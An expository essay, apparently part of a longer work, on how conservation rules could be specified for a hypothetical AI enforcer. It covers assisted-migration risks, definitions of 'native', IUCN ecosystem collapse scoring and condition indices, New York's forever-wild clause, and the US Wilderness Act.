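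Larger releases followed. In 2022 DBCA, the state's conservation department, and university researchers released 44 tortoises in Scott National Park to test it as a permanent site. The species may live for 100 years, according to the University of Western Australia's *Threatened turtles carry the weight of climate change on their backs*, so it will take decades to learn whether the population is growing. The southern wetlands also hold threatened fish, including the salamanderfish, and researchers are still studying how the tortoise would affect them. An AI required to protect both the tortoise and the fish might be unable to do both.

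### What old forestry plantations add

Foresters have run longer experiments called provenance trials, in which they collect seed of one species from many places, plant it side by side, and compare how the trees grow. Most of these moves stay within the species' range, so the trials test where seed should come from and provide little evidence about species new to an area.

A lodgepole pine trial that began in British Columbia in 1974 shows why the length of a trial matters. At the northern sites, trees from the warmer south grew as well as local trees until 1992, when a spring frost permanently slowed the southern trees' growth. A researcher who had ended the trial after 15 years would have confidently recommended southern seed. In a Douglas fir trial, the poorer survival of some seed sources became visible only after more than two decades.

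Results for spruce are more encouraging. White spruce from near the southern edge of its range outgrew local spruce when foresters planted it further north in Canada. But plants from warmer places do not always do better. *Plants adapted to warmer climate do not outperform regional plants during a natural heat wave* reports a field test of several species and recommends regional seed as the default until there is better evidence. Early success can also be misleading, as studies of lichens show. *Does Epiphytic Lichen Translocation Work?*, a 2026 review, finds that most studies lasted one or two years. One lichen that established well declined substantially over 14 years, and another survived for 20 years without spreading.

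Two Canadian studies examined the other species living where people had moved trees or fish. Four decades after foresters moved Douglas fir up to 450 km, the number of fungus species on its roots did not depend on how far it had been moved. In Banff National Park, mountain lakes stocked with trout held about as many kinds of invertebrates as fishless lakes, but a different mix, so an AI that only counted species would have missed this difference.

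### How often moved species do harm

Invasion records go back much further than the trials, and some of the damage they document came from moves that conservationists or wildlife managers had planned. Managers introduced the American red squirrel to Newfoundland to feed the declining pine marten. The squirrels ate the spruce cones that the local red crossbill depended on, and the bird almost died out. Introductions are often worse on islands like Newfoundland, but a planned introduction also did damage on the mainland, at Flathead Lake in Montana. Managers added a North American shrimp to the lake as food for salmon. The shrimp stayed on the lake bottom by day, out of the salmon's reach, and competed with them for food. The salmon population crashed, as did the population of eagles that ate them.

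Mueller and Hellmann (2008), in *An Assessment of Invasion Risk from Assisted Migration*, asked how typical such cases were. They sorted invasive species in the United States by origin and found that far fewer came from elsewhere in North America than from other continents, but that those few were just as likely to do severe damage. Fish and crustaceans were the most dangerous. Mueller and Hellmann concluded that assisted migration was unlikely to create an invader, but that the invader's effects could be large.

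Ricciardi and Simberloff found that among 204 successful introductions of mammals worldwide, at least 15% of the species that people had moved within a continent had reduced some native population. Moves between continents and to remote islands were worse. For fish introduced to California and the Great Lakes, they found no significant difference in how often species from the same continent and species from abroad did severe harm.

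These results are compatible, because the two papers divide by different totals. A list of known invaders shows where invaders come from. It can't show what share of moved species become invaders, because it leaves out the harmless ones. Ricciardi and Simberloff's count includes harmless arrivals but leaves out introductions that failed, which raises the apparent risk of any given attempt. The definition of harm matters too:

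| What people moved | What counted as harm | Share that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals that established themselves elsewhere on the same continent | A decline in at least one native population | At least 15% |
| American plants found growing wild in New England, outside their native range | Botanists list them as invasive or potentially invasive | 1.1% to 2.7% (4 to 10 of about 374) |
| 1,014 kinds of organism in American conservation programmes over 125 years | A loss of biodiversity | About 0.1% (one case) |

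The last figure, which Twardek and colleagues take from an earlier review, is the least informative about assisted migration, because many of the programmes it covers returned species to places where they had lived before. All three figures are also too low if nobody looked for harm that occurred.

Small risks add up when an AI enforces protections for centuries. Suppose it approved fifty plant moves, each with an independent 1.1% chance of producing an invader. The chance of at least one invader would be 42%. At 2.7% per move it would be 75%, and at 15%, the rate for mammals, it would be almost certain. An AI that approved each move because its own risk was small could therefore accept a total risk that a limit on the whole series would rule out.

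Harm from moving a species can also take decades to appear. In 1959 managers put a Japanese smelt into Californian reservoirs, where it seemed harmless. After 35 years it turned up in an estuary and began to interbreed with the endangered delta smelt. None of the six conservation trials has lasted 35 years.

### What conservationists think

Because there is so little direct evidence, some researchers have asked experts for their judgment. In 2015, Debra Javeline, Jessica Hellmann and colleagues reported a survey of 2,329 scientists who had published on biodiversity. On average, the respondents expected climate change to drive 9.5% of species extinct within a century, and climate change and other causes combined to drive 21% extinct, though more than three-quarters said they were uncertain of their estimates. A majority preferred to reduce the losses with protected areas or corridors. Most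 were open to moving species in some circumstances, particularly to prevent an extinction or to get past human-made barriers. They were divided on whether moving would work for most groups of organisms, but were more hopeful about woody plants, land insects and mammals. Their main fear was that the moved species would drive others extinct.

The sample is large, but it measures opinion from a time when there were even fewer results than now. The optimism about mammals is also hard to reconcile with the 15% figure. An AI that learned from these answers would reproduce the experts' guesses without any better evidence.

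Smaller studies suggest why the experts differ. Mark Neff and Brendon Larson (2014) found four perspectives among scientists and managers. Twardek and colleagues, who cite this work, report that support for moving species depends on values and policy strategy at least as much as on how people understand the technical questions. They add that acceptance seems to depend on whether the move stays within the species' range. The definition of the range, and so of "native", therefore matters for acceptance as well as for machine enforcement.

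### Three definitions of "native" in the spruce reserve

Suppose that in year fifty, a forester plants oaks in the hypothetical reserve, using acorns from a valley 150 km to the south, because the reserve's climate is becoming like the valley's. Under a definition by historical range, the oak is native if it grew in the reserve before some cutoff date. Surveyors found no oaks when the reserve was designated, and records back to 1500 mention none. But suppose pollen in a bog shows that oaks grew in the reserve 6,000 years ago, when summers were warmer. Whether the AI treats the oak as native then depends on how far back the drafters let it look.

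A definition by unaided arrival counts a species as native if it came without people's help. The distinction is a real one. Ricciardi (2007) considered the claim that "non-native" is an arbitrary label, since species have always spread, and argued that the present wave of human-assisted invasions has no precedent. The planted oak fails this test, but a jay may carry one of its acorns across the stream, and the drafters must decide whether the seedling inherits its parent's status. If the seedling counts as native, anyone can make a species native by planting it and waiting one generation. If it inherits non-native status, so will all its descendants, and after 300 years the AI will have to trace the ancestry of every oak in the valley. Warming blurs this test, as it blurs a ban on human interference, because a beetle that flies in on its own may have come because people warmed the climate.

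The third definition is based on a species' projected range. Twardek and colleagues describe assisted migration as a move to an area where a species "would be predicted to move as climate changes" if human barriers or lack of time did not prevent it. The planted oak meets that description because it lacked only the time to get there on its own. But if the drafters call every species in its projected range native, nativeness depends on a model, and a new version of the model could change a standing oak from a protected tree to a weed. The model's target year also matters, because parts of the southern wetlands that may suit the swamp tortoise in 2060 are too cool for it today.

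The definitions also differ over other trees in the reserve:

| Tree | Historical range | Unaided arrival | Projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak the forester plants | Intruder, unless the rule looks back 6,000 years | Intruder | Native |
| Oak from a jay's acorn, parent planted | Same as the planted oak | Depends on whether parentage counts | Native |
| Spruce the forester plants, from southern seed | Native as a species, foreign as a local strain | Intruder | Native until the model rules spruce out |
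| Wild spruce still alive in year 150 | Native | Native | Possibly an intruder |

The last row shows a serious problem with the forward-looking definition. By year 150 the valley is too warm for spruce, so an AI that protected only species in their projected range could let someone cut down the last old spruces in the reserve. Unaided arrival is too strict, because it would rule out spruce that the AI had planted to repair the damage from the pumps, unless the drafters exempted restoration.

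Lawmakers have begun to choose among these definitions. The EU's restoration law counts a tree species as native to a place if it could get there by itself, and a 2023 US rule lets officials release endangered species outside their historical range.

### Member, intruder or neutral

Labelling a species is of little use until the drafters say how the AI should treat it. If the oak is a protected member, felling it is a breach, and anyone who wants to stop a neighbour from using land can plant one there. If it is an intruder, the AI must remove it, which would be a disaster if the original oaks in the south had died out by then. This could happen with the Florida torreya, whose planted trees might one day be the only ones left.

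Neutral status avoids both mistakes at first, because the AI would neither protect the oaks nor remove them while it watched what they did to the species already present. But waiting for better evidence makes the experiment harder to undo. If the oaks spread outward at 100 metres a year from one planting, then after 35 years, the delay in the case of the Japanese smelt, they could occupy a circle 7 km across. That is about 38 square kilometres, a tenth of the reserve, and removing them would do far more damage than pulling up the first seedlings. Real oaks would probably spread more slowly, but the trade-off would remain.

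A workable compromise would base a species' status on what could be lost. A common species planted for timber could stay neutral for a century, subject to removal if it displaced other species. The last population of an endangered species should be protected from the day it arrives, wherever it is. The AI would therefore need to know how the species was doing both inside the reserve and everywhere else.

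### Facts, and a weight that no trial supplies

Longer trials would settle some of these disputes, such as whether southern spruce survives late frosts, how often moved plants become invasive, and whether the swamp tortoise harms the salamanderfish. Better records of failed introductions would narrow the gap between the base rates.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone agreed that a beetle had a 60% chance of extinction if left alone and a 30% chance if moved, and that the move had a 15% chance of wiping out one native species in its new home. If every extinction counts the same, moving the beetle is better because the expected loss is 0.45 species instead of 0.6. Someone who thinks causing an extinction is three times as bad as failing to prevent one would get 0.75 for the move and refuse it. The two options are equal if causing an extinction is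 twice as bad. Someone who shares Eric Katz's concern for the history of a place might refuse even if the move were perfectly safe, because a planted population interrupts that history.

An enforcing AI has to use some weight every time it approves or forbids moving a species, so the drafters should write that weight into the rule.

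## Standard tests of ecosystem collapse and condition

An enforcing AI needs several numbers that somebody has to choose, including a weight for causing an extinction. Conservation bodies face similar choices, and some have tried to write theirs down so that different assessors would rate the same evidence alike. The most ambitious attempt is the IUCN Red List of Ecosystems, which rates how close an ecosystem is to collapse. IUCN adopted the list's criteria in 2014 and modelled them on those of its older list of threatened species. In *Assessing risk of ecosystem collapse in a changing climate*, Rowland, Nicholson and colleagues count more than 4,000 ecosystem types that assessors have already rated.

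### Describing the type

*Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) sets out the theory behind the list. It keeps four elements from Tansley's idea of an ecosystem: a set of species, its physical surroundings, the interactions within and between them, and the space where these occur. An assessor must describe all four before scoring anything.

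In the description, the assessor names only the "characteristic native biota", the native species that distinguish the ecosystem from others or play a major role in how it functions. In the invented reserve these might be the spruce, the crossbills that eat its seeds, the fungi on its roots and the mosses in its shade. Most other plants could appear or disappear without affecting the score. This removes much of the difficulty with slow turnover, but it doesn't help when the climate drives out the spruce.

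Keith's team chose to measure risk to species instead of risk to an ecosystem's functions or services. A change that improves a service can harm wildlife. The team also thought people would judge a change in function differently from place to place, whereas losing the characteristic species was clearly bad for conservation.

Version 2.0 of IUCN's guidelines (2024) also requires assessors to diagram the main causes and effects in the ecosystem, usually with fewer than 12 parts, and to classify the ecosystem in IUCN's Global Ecosystem Typology, which has six levels. The top three levels group ecosystems by how they work, and the lower three separate them by their species. Assessors may score only units from the lower three levels, because the upper ones are too broad. If birch and pine replaced the spruce, the valley might well stay in the same third-level group, which covers northern and high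 mountain forests, while its sixth-level type disappeared. A rule written at the third level would therefore protect forest in general, while one written at the sixth would protect spruce.

How broadly the unit is defined can also change its score. Suppose pine has replaced half of the lost spruce, so that conifers still cover 45% of the reserve. An assessor who defined the unit as conifer forest would find a loss of 15 percentage points instead of 30. A landowner would prefer the broader unit because it shows a smaller loss. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* warned that assessors might come under pressure to choose units for political reasons.

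### Choosing a point of collapse

Under the guidelines, an ecosystem has collapsed when all its occurrences have lost their defining features and no longer sustain the characteristic species. This can happen long before the last of those species disappears, for instance when the dominant trees become too scarce to reproduce.

IUCN uses the Aral Sea as an example of ecosystem collapse. The water level was roughly stable from 1911 to 1960, and the sea held 20 species of freshwater fish and more than 150 invertebrates. Farmers then took so much water from its two rivers that the sea shrank and became ten times saltier. By 2005 surveyors recorded only 28 aquatic species. The guidelines place the collapse between 1976 and 1989, when most of the species disappeared but plenty of water remained. An assessor could follow the decline through the number of fish species, the volume of water or the surface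 area. Satellites measure surface area easily, but of the three it is the least closely tied to what lived there.

An enforcing AI that relied on satellite maps could mistake a degraded forest for a healthy one. According to Rowland and colleagues, Australia's mountain ash forest has kept its area for 50 years but is Critically Endangered because it has lost the old trees whose hollows shelter birds and mammals.

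For the spruce reserve, 25% cover is a reasonable collapse point because spruce could no longer regenerate below it, which fits the guidelines' focus on reproduction. Another assessor might choose 10% because scattered old trees would still support crossbills and fungi until cover fell that low. The guidelines allow for such disagreement by calling for a best estimate with upper and lower bounds.

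They also allow an assessor to classify an ecosystem as Collapsed only when more than 99% certain. Otherwise, the assessor must list it as Critically Endangered. This rule would make it harder for the pumps' owners to claim that the forest was already gone.

### Scoring the spruce reserve

Assessors score an ecosystem on up to five criteria:

- A: its area has shrunk.
- B: it occupies a small area and is declining or under threat.
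- C: its physical surroundings have degraded.
- D: its biological processes or the interactions among its species have broken down.
- E: a simulation model gives a high probability of collapse.

An ecosystem's overall rating is its worst result on any criterion. Criteria C and D use relative severity, the loss to date as a share of the loss that would cause collapse. For spruce cover, that is the starting cover minus the present cover, divided by the starting cover minus the collapse point. If the decline affects at least 80% of the area, a severity of 30% makes an ecosystem Vulnerable, 50% Endangered and 80% Critically Endangered. For losses since 1750, the thresholds are 50%, 70% and 90%.

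In year fifty, when spruce covers 30% of the reserve, the results depend on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Relative severity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 60%, collapse at 10% | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% | Endangered |
| Baseline taken late, at 40%; collapse at 10% | 10 ÷ 30 | 33% | Vulnerable |
| Baseline 60%, collapse at 25% | 30 ÷ 35 | 86% | Critically Endangered |
| Baseline of 1750, 75%; collapse at 10% | 45 ÷ 65 | 69% | Vulnerable, on the looser bands |
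| No pumps, so cover is 40%; baseline 60%, collapse at 10% | 20 ÷ 50 | 40% | Vulnerable |

The category is less sensitive to the collapse point than the table suggests. With a baseline of 60%, any collapse point up to 22.5% gives Endangered, so experts who agreed that collapse lay somewhere between 5% and 20% would not need to agree on an exact figure. The late baseline matters more, because it leaves out 20 of the 30 points lost.

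The result also depends on the time frame. Assessors consider decline over the last 50 years, the next 50, any 50-year period that includes the present, and the whole period since 1750. The 50-year windows move forward as time passes, while the 1750 baseline stays fixed. If the pumps stopped and spruce cover held at 30% for another half-century, the test of the last 50 years would show no decline, and only the 1750 test would still show the loss. The 1750 test is also more lenient, because it requires a larger decline for the same threat category.

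The assessor also has to choose how to project the decline over the next 50 years. If cover fell by six points a decade, it would reach the 10% collapse point in about year 83, making the forest Critically Endangered. If cover instead halved every fifty years, it would be 15% in year 100. The forest would then have lost 15 of the 20 points between today's 30% and collapse, a severity of 75%, which is only Endangered. IUCN considers a constant proportional decline a reasonable default, so an AI following the guidelines would probably pick the milder forecast unless it had evidence against it.

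Criterion B causes a different problem for a single reserve. An ecosystem whose occurrences all fit inside 2,000 square kilometres is Critically Endangered if it is also in continuing decline, and the reserve covers only 400. If drafters assessed the reserve alone, almost any sustained decline would make it Critically Endangered, however much spruce remained. The guidelines accept such results for small areas because an ecosystem really is more likely to be lost from a small part of its range. But if the reserve enters the category almost immediately, an AI can't use the category to tell whether conditions are getting worse.

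The opposite problem arises if the drafters use the ecosystem type's rating for its whole range. The pumps could kill every spruce in the reserve, but the type would not count as collapsed while it survived elsewhere. Dana Bergstrom and colleagues studied 19 Australian ecosystems and found that all had collapsed locally but none completely. A breach test for one place would therefore have to use the severity calculation without the overall category.

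### Objections to the list

Boitani, Mace and Rondinini (2015), in *Challenging the Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, criticised the draft while IUCN was still considering it. They argued that species are relatively well-described units, but that nobody had a consistent way to classify ecosystems. They did not think collapse was comparable to extinction, and they found no scientific basis for the thresholds. The blog ConservationBytes (2022) quotes them as calling the definition of collapse "so vague" that assessors could, and often would have to, define it separately for each ecosystem. According to the blog, the field has made little progress since.

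Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues replied the same year, in *The IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, that species are also imprecise units. Taxonomists use several conflicting definitions of a species, and most revisions of a group redraw its boundaries, but the species list has been useful for about 50 years. The paper's best evidence for the ecosystem list came from Australia, where lists of threatened ecological communities have survived court challenges when the communities were described well enough. This matters for an enforcing AI because owners with money at stake will test every boundary it draws.

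They also distinguished decision thresholds from ecological thresholds. A decision threshold, such as 30% or 50%, sorts ecosystems into categories and needs only to be useful. An ecological threshold is a point at which an ecosystem's behaviour changes. IUCN had earlier raised the minimum decline for listing a species as Vulnerable from 20% to 30% because it feared that too many species in some groups would qualify. A population that had fallen by 25% therefore stopped qualifying, although neither the population nor biological theory had changed.

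This reply works well for the bands but less well for the collapse point, which the assessor puts into the formula as if it described how the ecosystem behaves. Newton (2021), in *Strengthening the Scientific Basis of Ecosystem Collapse Risk Assessments*, supports the Red List's aim but agrees that the reply left this difficulty partly unanswered. He objects to the word "collapse" because in ordinary English it means a sudden change, whereas the Red List also counts slow transitions. He suggests calling the endpoint a complete transformation, or reserving "collapse" for abrupt and lasting changes, which could apply to a single place.

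The evidence he reviews also conflicts on whether thresholds are common. Gregory Cooper and colleagues found that large ecosystems change disproportionately fast for their size, so evenly spaced bands might be inappropriate. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues examined 36 meta-analyses and concluded that ecosystems under human pressure usually change gradually, without a threshold. Assessors often do not know the collapse point for mangroves.

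If Hillebrand's team is right about spruce forests, no amount of monitoring will reveal a true collapse point, and the drafters would have to set one by convention. A machine could still enforce it, just as it can enforce a speed limit of 50 km an hour, which is also a convention. The convention would become dangerous only if the AI treated it as a true collapse point and let people remove spruce freely down to 26%.

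### Warming and novel ecosystems

The Red List's main defect as a breach test is that it ignores causes, as its designers intended. IUCN treats a past decline as a sign of future risk "irrespective of cause". The spruce forest in the table above would be Vulnerable even without the pumps, which moved it only one category further. An AI that treated the rating as proof of a breach would fine a landowner who had not caused the decline.

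Keith and colleagues argue that the list should report the risk from climate change and leave the response to others. A warming ecosystem counts as collapsed only if it loses its defining features. They accept that people may sometimes welcome the novel ecosystem that follows, but they see interpreting ecosystems produced by climates that exist nowhere today as a major challenge.

Once an ecosystem has fully collapsed, the guidelines let assessors rate the novel ecosystem that replaces it in its own right, as a semi-natural or human-made type. Norway's coastal heathland, for example, exists because people cleared the forest and kept the land open for thousands of years by burning and grazing. As farmers gave this up, trees returned, and the heathland is now Endangered. Norwegian law requires the state to safeguard it. To protect this ecosystem type, an AI would have to arrange the burning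 that maintains it, which it would have to forbid if it were enforcing freedom from human interference.

Assessors must not mistake a damaged ecosystem for a new type. IUCN warns that reclassifying a degraded forest as semi-natural can make the risk look much lower than it is. Its practical test is to look for healthy counterparts in the same landscape, since a degraded ecosystem should have recognisable ones. In the spruce valley, this test would fail if the pumps had damaged every stand, because no healthy one would remain for comparison and the birch wood would look like a separate type.

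Warming may also move the collapse point. Rowland and colleagues note that most assessments assume species do not adapt, although adaptation would probably lower the risk. If spruce seedlings came to tolerate open ground and the forest could regenerate at 15% cover instead of 25%, the severity in year fifty would fall from 86% to 67%. The rating would improve from Critically Endangered to Endangered without any change in tree cover. One coral reef assessment used two collapse points, one for corals that adapt to warmer water and one for corals that don't. Rowland's team recommends reassessing every five to ten years, which over three centuries would create at least 30 opportunities to revise the threshold and to lobby for changes to it.

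### How far assessors agree

Boitani's charge of vagueness would be easier to judge if separate teams had scored the same ecosystems from the same records. The published trial offers only indirect evidence. In it, Keith and colleagues applied the criteria to 20 ecosystems and reported that the results were consistent with assessments by local experts and authorities. Those experts may have relied on much the same data and assumptions, so the agreement is better evidence that the criteria give sensible results than that independent teams would reach the same ones. Keith's team accepted some risk of inconsistent use to get a method that works in caves, seas and forests.

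Assessors use judgement at nearly every step, including when they set the type's boundary, draw the diagram, choose an indicator and set the collapse point. The guidelines call expert opinion "notoriously unreliable" and set out a procedure to improve it. At least three experts each give the highest and lowest plausible values, a best estimate and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. They see one another's figures without names, discuss the reasons and revise their own figures privately, and the organiser averages the results. IUCN recommends this because averages are usually more accurate than the best individual expert, and because an expert's experience and standing do not predict accuracy.

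If three experts put the collapse of the spruce forest at 10%, 20% and 25%, the average would be about 18%, and the severity would be 72%, or Endangered. An enforcing AI could repeat the procedure as often as needed, but three copies of one model would not replace three experts, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes and averaging would not cancel them.

### Condition and intactness

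Other measures assess an ecosystem's current condition rather than its risk of collapse. In 2021 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a standard for ecosystem accounting, under which governments record the area and condition of their ecosystems much as they record income and output. IUCN describes the standard as complementary to the Red List, and both use the same typology. Statisticians choose variables such as tree cover, soil moisture and bird numbers, and rescale each so that 0 is a fully degraded state and 1 is a reference condition.

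If 60% spruce cover scores 1 and the 10% collapse point scores 0, the reserve's present 30% scores 0.4, which is 1 minus the Red List's severity of 60%. Statisticians may then combine the variables into a single index. If soil moisture scored 0.8 and birds 0.9, the average would be 0.7, which suggests a fairly healthy forest even though it has lost half its spruce. Keith and colleagues rejected combined indices for the Red List partly because averaging hides such declines.

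Statisticians record a change of ecosystem type separately from a change in condition. Once they reclassify the valley as birch forest, they record a loss of spruce forest in the area account and start measuring the valley's condition against a birch forest reference. Its condition score might then jump from 0.4 to 0.9. An AI that monitored only this score would wrongly register a recovery, so it would have to read the area account as well.

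Intactness indices compare the abundance of many species with an estimate of what it would be without modern human pressure. Robert Scholes and Reinette Biggs proposed the best-known version, the Biodiversity Intactness Index, in 2005. Experts estimate what share of each species group's original population survives under each land use. The index averages these shares, giving more weight to larger areas and to groups with more species. *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) uses expert scores for nine land uses.

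The method suits large regions with few surveys. It would miss the damage in the spruce reserve because pumping water from under a forest does not change the land use, so the expert score would stay the same. Direct counts would help only a little. If 40 of 200 species depended on spruce and had fallen to 50% of their reference levels, while the others were at 95%, the index would still be 86%.

Ecological integrity indices rely more on comparison with real places. James Karr's index of biotic integrity, proposed in 1981 for streams in the American Midwest, scores twelve features of the fish community against those expected in a similar stream with little disturbance. The IUCN guidelines also base their reference states for integrity on several sites with minimal exposure to pressures such as farming, mining and logging. Their examples of pressures do not include climate change, which hardly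 any site could avoid.

### The Green Status of Species

IUCN's Green Status of Species, launched in 2021, measures recovery instead of risk. Assessors divide a species' range into units and give each unit 0 points if the species is absent, 3 if it is present, 6 if its population is viable and 9 if it also plays its normal ecological role. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The range includes the places where the species lived before people greatly reduced it, and can also include areas it is expected to occupy as the climate changes.

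Suppose spruce once lived in four units. It is now functional in two, viable in one and gone from the fourth, in the south, so it scores 24 points out of 36, or 67%. Warming then makes a fifth unit further north suitable, and a few spruces arrive there. The score becomes 27 out of 45, or 60%. Counting the new range lowers the score until the species establishes itself there, which gives a guardian a reason to help it move. If spruce became functional in the north, the score would rise to 73%, even if the southern unit remained empty.

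The method also estimates what the score would be today if nobody had ever tried to conserve the species, and counts the difference from the actual score as the effect of past conservation. Like the 40% spruce cover in the reserve, this estimate is a hypothetical baseline, and it depends just as heavily on the assessor's view of what would have happened. The measure follows species across their whole range, so it could guide an AI responsible for many reserves but could not show whether somebody had harmed this one.

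The five measures hold different things constant:

| Measure | What stays constant | Where experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Red List of Ecosystems | The type's defining features and the 1750 baseline | The unit, the indicator, the collapse point and any missing data |
| UN condition accounts | The reference level for each type | Which variables to use, what counts as 1, and when the type has changed |
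| Biodiversity Intactness Index | The reference population of each group of species | How much survives under each land use |
| Index of biotic integrity | The low level of disturbance at the comparison sites | Which sites qualify and how to score each feature |
| Green Status of Species | The species and its historical range | Where the species should be and how well it is doing there |

Comparison sites have an advantage over the other baselines because they warm along with the place the AI is judging. If spruce has fallen to 40% in a similar valley that the drafters kept free of pumps, the reserve's severity against that valley is 10 divided by 30, or 33%, and none of that is due to the climate.

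The calculation also becomes less reliable over time. By year 100 the unpumped valley would have 20% spruce cover, only ten points above the collapse point, and each point of difference between the valleys would add 10% to the severity, compared with 2% at designation. A small surveying error could then move the reserve from one category to another. In year 125 the unpumped valley would reach 10%, and the formula would divide by zero. The AI would need a description of the next ecosystem, and a reference for it, well before then.

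## Nature rules meant to last for ever: New York's Forest Preserve, US wilderness and conservation easements

The Red List formula would work in the spruce reserve for only 125 years. Lawyers who drafted permanent nature rules in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries mostly used a few ordinary words instead of numbers. Some of those rules are now old enough to show how that wording has worked over time.

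### New York's forever wild clause

New York State owns about 2.5 million acres (10,000 square kilometres) of forest in the Adirondack Mountains, and more in the Catskills. Since 1895 its constitution has required that this Forest Preserve "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands". Nobody may lease, sell or exchange the land, or sell, remove or destroy its timber.

The first part of that wording had already failed as an ordinary statute. Judge Rivera (2021), in *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation*, recounts that the legislature enacted almost the same sentence in 1885. Two years later it let an official sell timber and land at the preserve's edges, and in 1893 it gave the Forest Commission, which ran the preserve, wide powers to sell timber and build roads. Delegates to a constitutional convention in 1894 then put the sentence in the state constitution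 and added the ban on removing or destroying timber. An amendment needs the approval of two separately elected legislatures and then of the voters. In 1896 the voters rejected, by 69% to 31%, a proposal to allow timber production, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Forest Preserve, Amendment 1 (1896)*.

The clause names no species, date or quantity and forbids only what people do, so birch could replace spruce throughout the Adirondacks without anyone breaking it. It may cover damage that people cause indirectly. The delegates added "destroyed" partly because dams had drowned trees, so a court might well find that the pumps in the invented reserve had destroyed timber. The court would still have to decide which trees the pumps had killed.

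The clause's two original sentences still stand, but voters have often amended it, usually to permit one particular project. Rivera counts 19 such amendments by 2021, while Protect the Adirondacks, the campaign group that brought the case, counts 17 since 1938 in *Article XIV, Section 1 of NYS Constitution has been amended 17 times*. The amendments allowed particular highways and ski trails on named mountains. In 2017 voters created a bank of 250 acres that towns can draw on for small public works. In November 2025 they approved another exception, for a winter sports complex near Lake Placid.

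### How many trees are too many

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has worked out most of the clause's meaning in two cases about winter sports. In 1930 it considered a bobsleigh run for the Lake Placid Olympics, which would have taken 2,500 trees and 4.5 acres. The judges rejected a literal reading that would have banned removing even dead wood. They allowed fire prevention, road repairs and facilities for visitors, provided that these did not remove timber "to any material degree". But they ruled that the clause prohibited the bobsleigh run, however small its share of the preserve.

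The later case concerned 27 miles of trails that the state had planned for snowmobiles travelling between villages. The trails were nine feet wide, or twelve on sharp curves and steep slopes. The trial judge allowed them. An appeal court read the clause as two separate rules, and found that the trails left the forest's wild character intact but destroyed too much timber. In 2021 the Court of Appeals ruled against the trails by four votes to two.

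The judges disagreed about whether small trees counted as "timber". Construction required cutting 6,184 trees at least three inches thick at chest height, or about 25,000 if seedlings and saplings were included. The lower courts had decided that "timber" meant trees of any size. Judge Leslie Stein, dissenting, pointed out that New York statutes of the 1890s distinguished timber from trees or set a minimum size for it. Delegates to a 1915 convention had proposed adding the word "trees", which suggested to her that "timber" did not already include them all. She also warned that counting seedlings would discourage upkeep of some 2,000 miles of hiking trails. The state's lawyers conceded, and she agreed, that the loss of small trees still mattered to the forest's wild character.

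Rivera, writing for the majority, gave both totals without choosing a definition of timber. She read the clause's two sentences as one rule, in which the ban on destroying timber was a means of keeping the forest wild, so she could consider the whole project. Workers would level the ground, remove rock, cut into slopes and, in places, clear a strip 20 feet wide. They would also shape the trails for motor vehicle speeds.

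Both sides applied the 1930 test, but they measured the damage differently. The trails would take more than twice as many sizeable trees in total as the bobsleigh run. But they would take only about 229 per mile, against 2,000 per mile for the run, which was a mile and a quarter long. Both projects were a negligible share of the preserve. The trails would clear about 27 acres of 2.5 million, or a thousandth of 1%. A machine that tested each project by its share of the forest would approve both, along with thousands of similar projects.

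Stein also argued that the plan benefited the forest overall, because the state was closing 46 miles of older snowmobile routes in more sensitive areas. The majority refused to weigh such benefits and said that if New Yorkers wanted the trails, they could amend the constitution, as they had done for roads and ski slopes.

Protect the Adirondacks counts eight of the twelve judges who heard the dispute as finding the trails unconstitutional, so a third still disagreed with the result after the rule had been in force for more than a century. Adirondack Explorer's *High court ruled to protect trees on paths* reported that the ruling left open which other projects were legal. From these cases, an enforcing AI could learn that cutting 6,184 trees over 27 miles was too much, and that nobody in the case had challenged the preserve's nearly 800 miles of other snowmobile trails. It would have little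 guidance on anything in between.

### "Untrammeled" and "natural"

The Wilderness Act of 1964 protects federal land that Congress designates as wilderness. Congress defined wilderness as a place "untrammeled by man" and required agencies to manage it to preserve its "natural conditions". It also banned motor vehicles, motorised equipment and aircraft landings, except for the minimum needed to run the area as wilderness.

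A trammel is a restraint. Wilderness Watch, a group that often sues under the Act, stresses that "untrammeled" does not mean untouched or pristine. A burnt forest or an old clearing can qualify if people have stopped controlling what happens there. "Natural" describes the condition of the place. "Untrammeled" and "natural" correspond roughly to freedom from interference and ecological integrity, respectively, two of the definitions tested on the spruce reserve.

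In a steady climate, managers could usually preserve a place's natural conditions by leaving it alone. As the climate warms, those conditions may disappear unless somebody intervenes, so managers may have to choose between preserving them and leaving the place alone.

Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior, is about 99% wilderness. Wolves probably reached it over the ice between 1948 and 1950. An average of 22 lived there afterwards, feeding on moose, but by 2017 there were only two. NPCA, a parks charity, reports that the ice once held for more than 50 days a year but for only seven in one recent winter, so few new wolves could cross.

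In its *Record of Decision* (2018), the National Park Service chose to bring 20 to 30 wolves to Isle Royale within three years. It rejected a plan to keep adding wolves for at least 20 years, and ruled out adding any after the fifth year, even if the introduction failed. It wanted to limit how much its interference damaged the island's untrammeled quality. Wilderness Watch wanted wolves to come and go on their own, and said that ice had connected the island to the mainland in three of the previous five years. No court ruled on the choice. The Park Service had moved 19 wolves to the island by autumn 2019. By early 2024 researchers counted about 30, and the number of moose had fallen from about 2,000 to about 840.

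The agency based its target on the average since the wolves arrived. An official applying "natural conditions" in 1940 would have found an island with moose and no wolves.

Giant sequoias can live for 3,000 years, but fires in 2020 and 2021 killed or fatally damaged nearly a fifth of them, according to Matern and Davis in *NPS must prove necessity and minimum impact for motorized equipment use*. People had made the fires worse by warming the climate and by putting out smaller fires for a century, which let fuel build up. In October 2023 the Park Service began replanting in two burnt groves. Wilderness Watch and other groups were already suing over its plan to thin and burn the forest around sequoias in designated wilderness, and in November they added the planting to their complaint. AccuWeather's *Why environmentalists are suing the National Park Service* quotes one of the groups saying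 that the agency must obey the Act.

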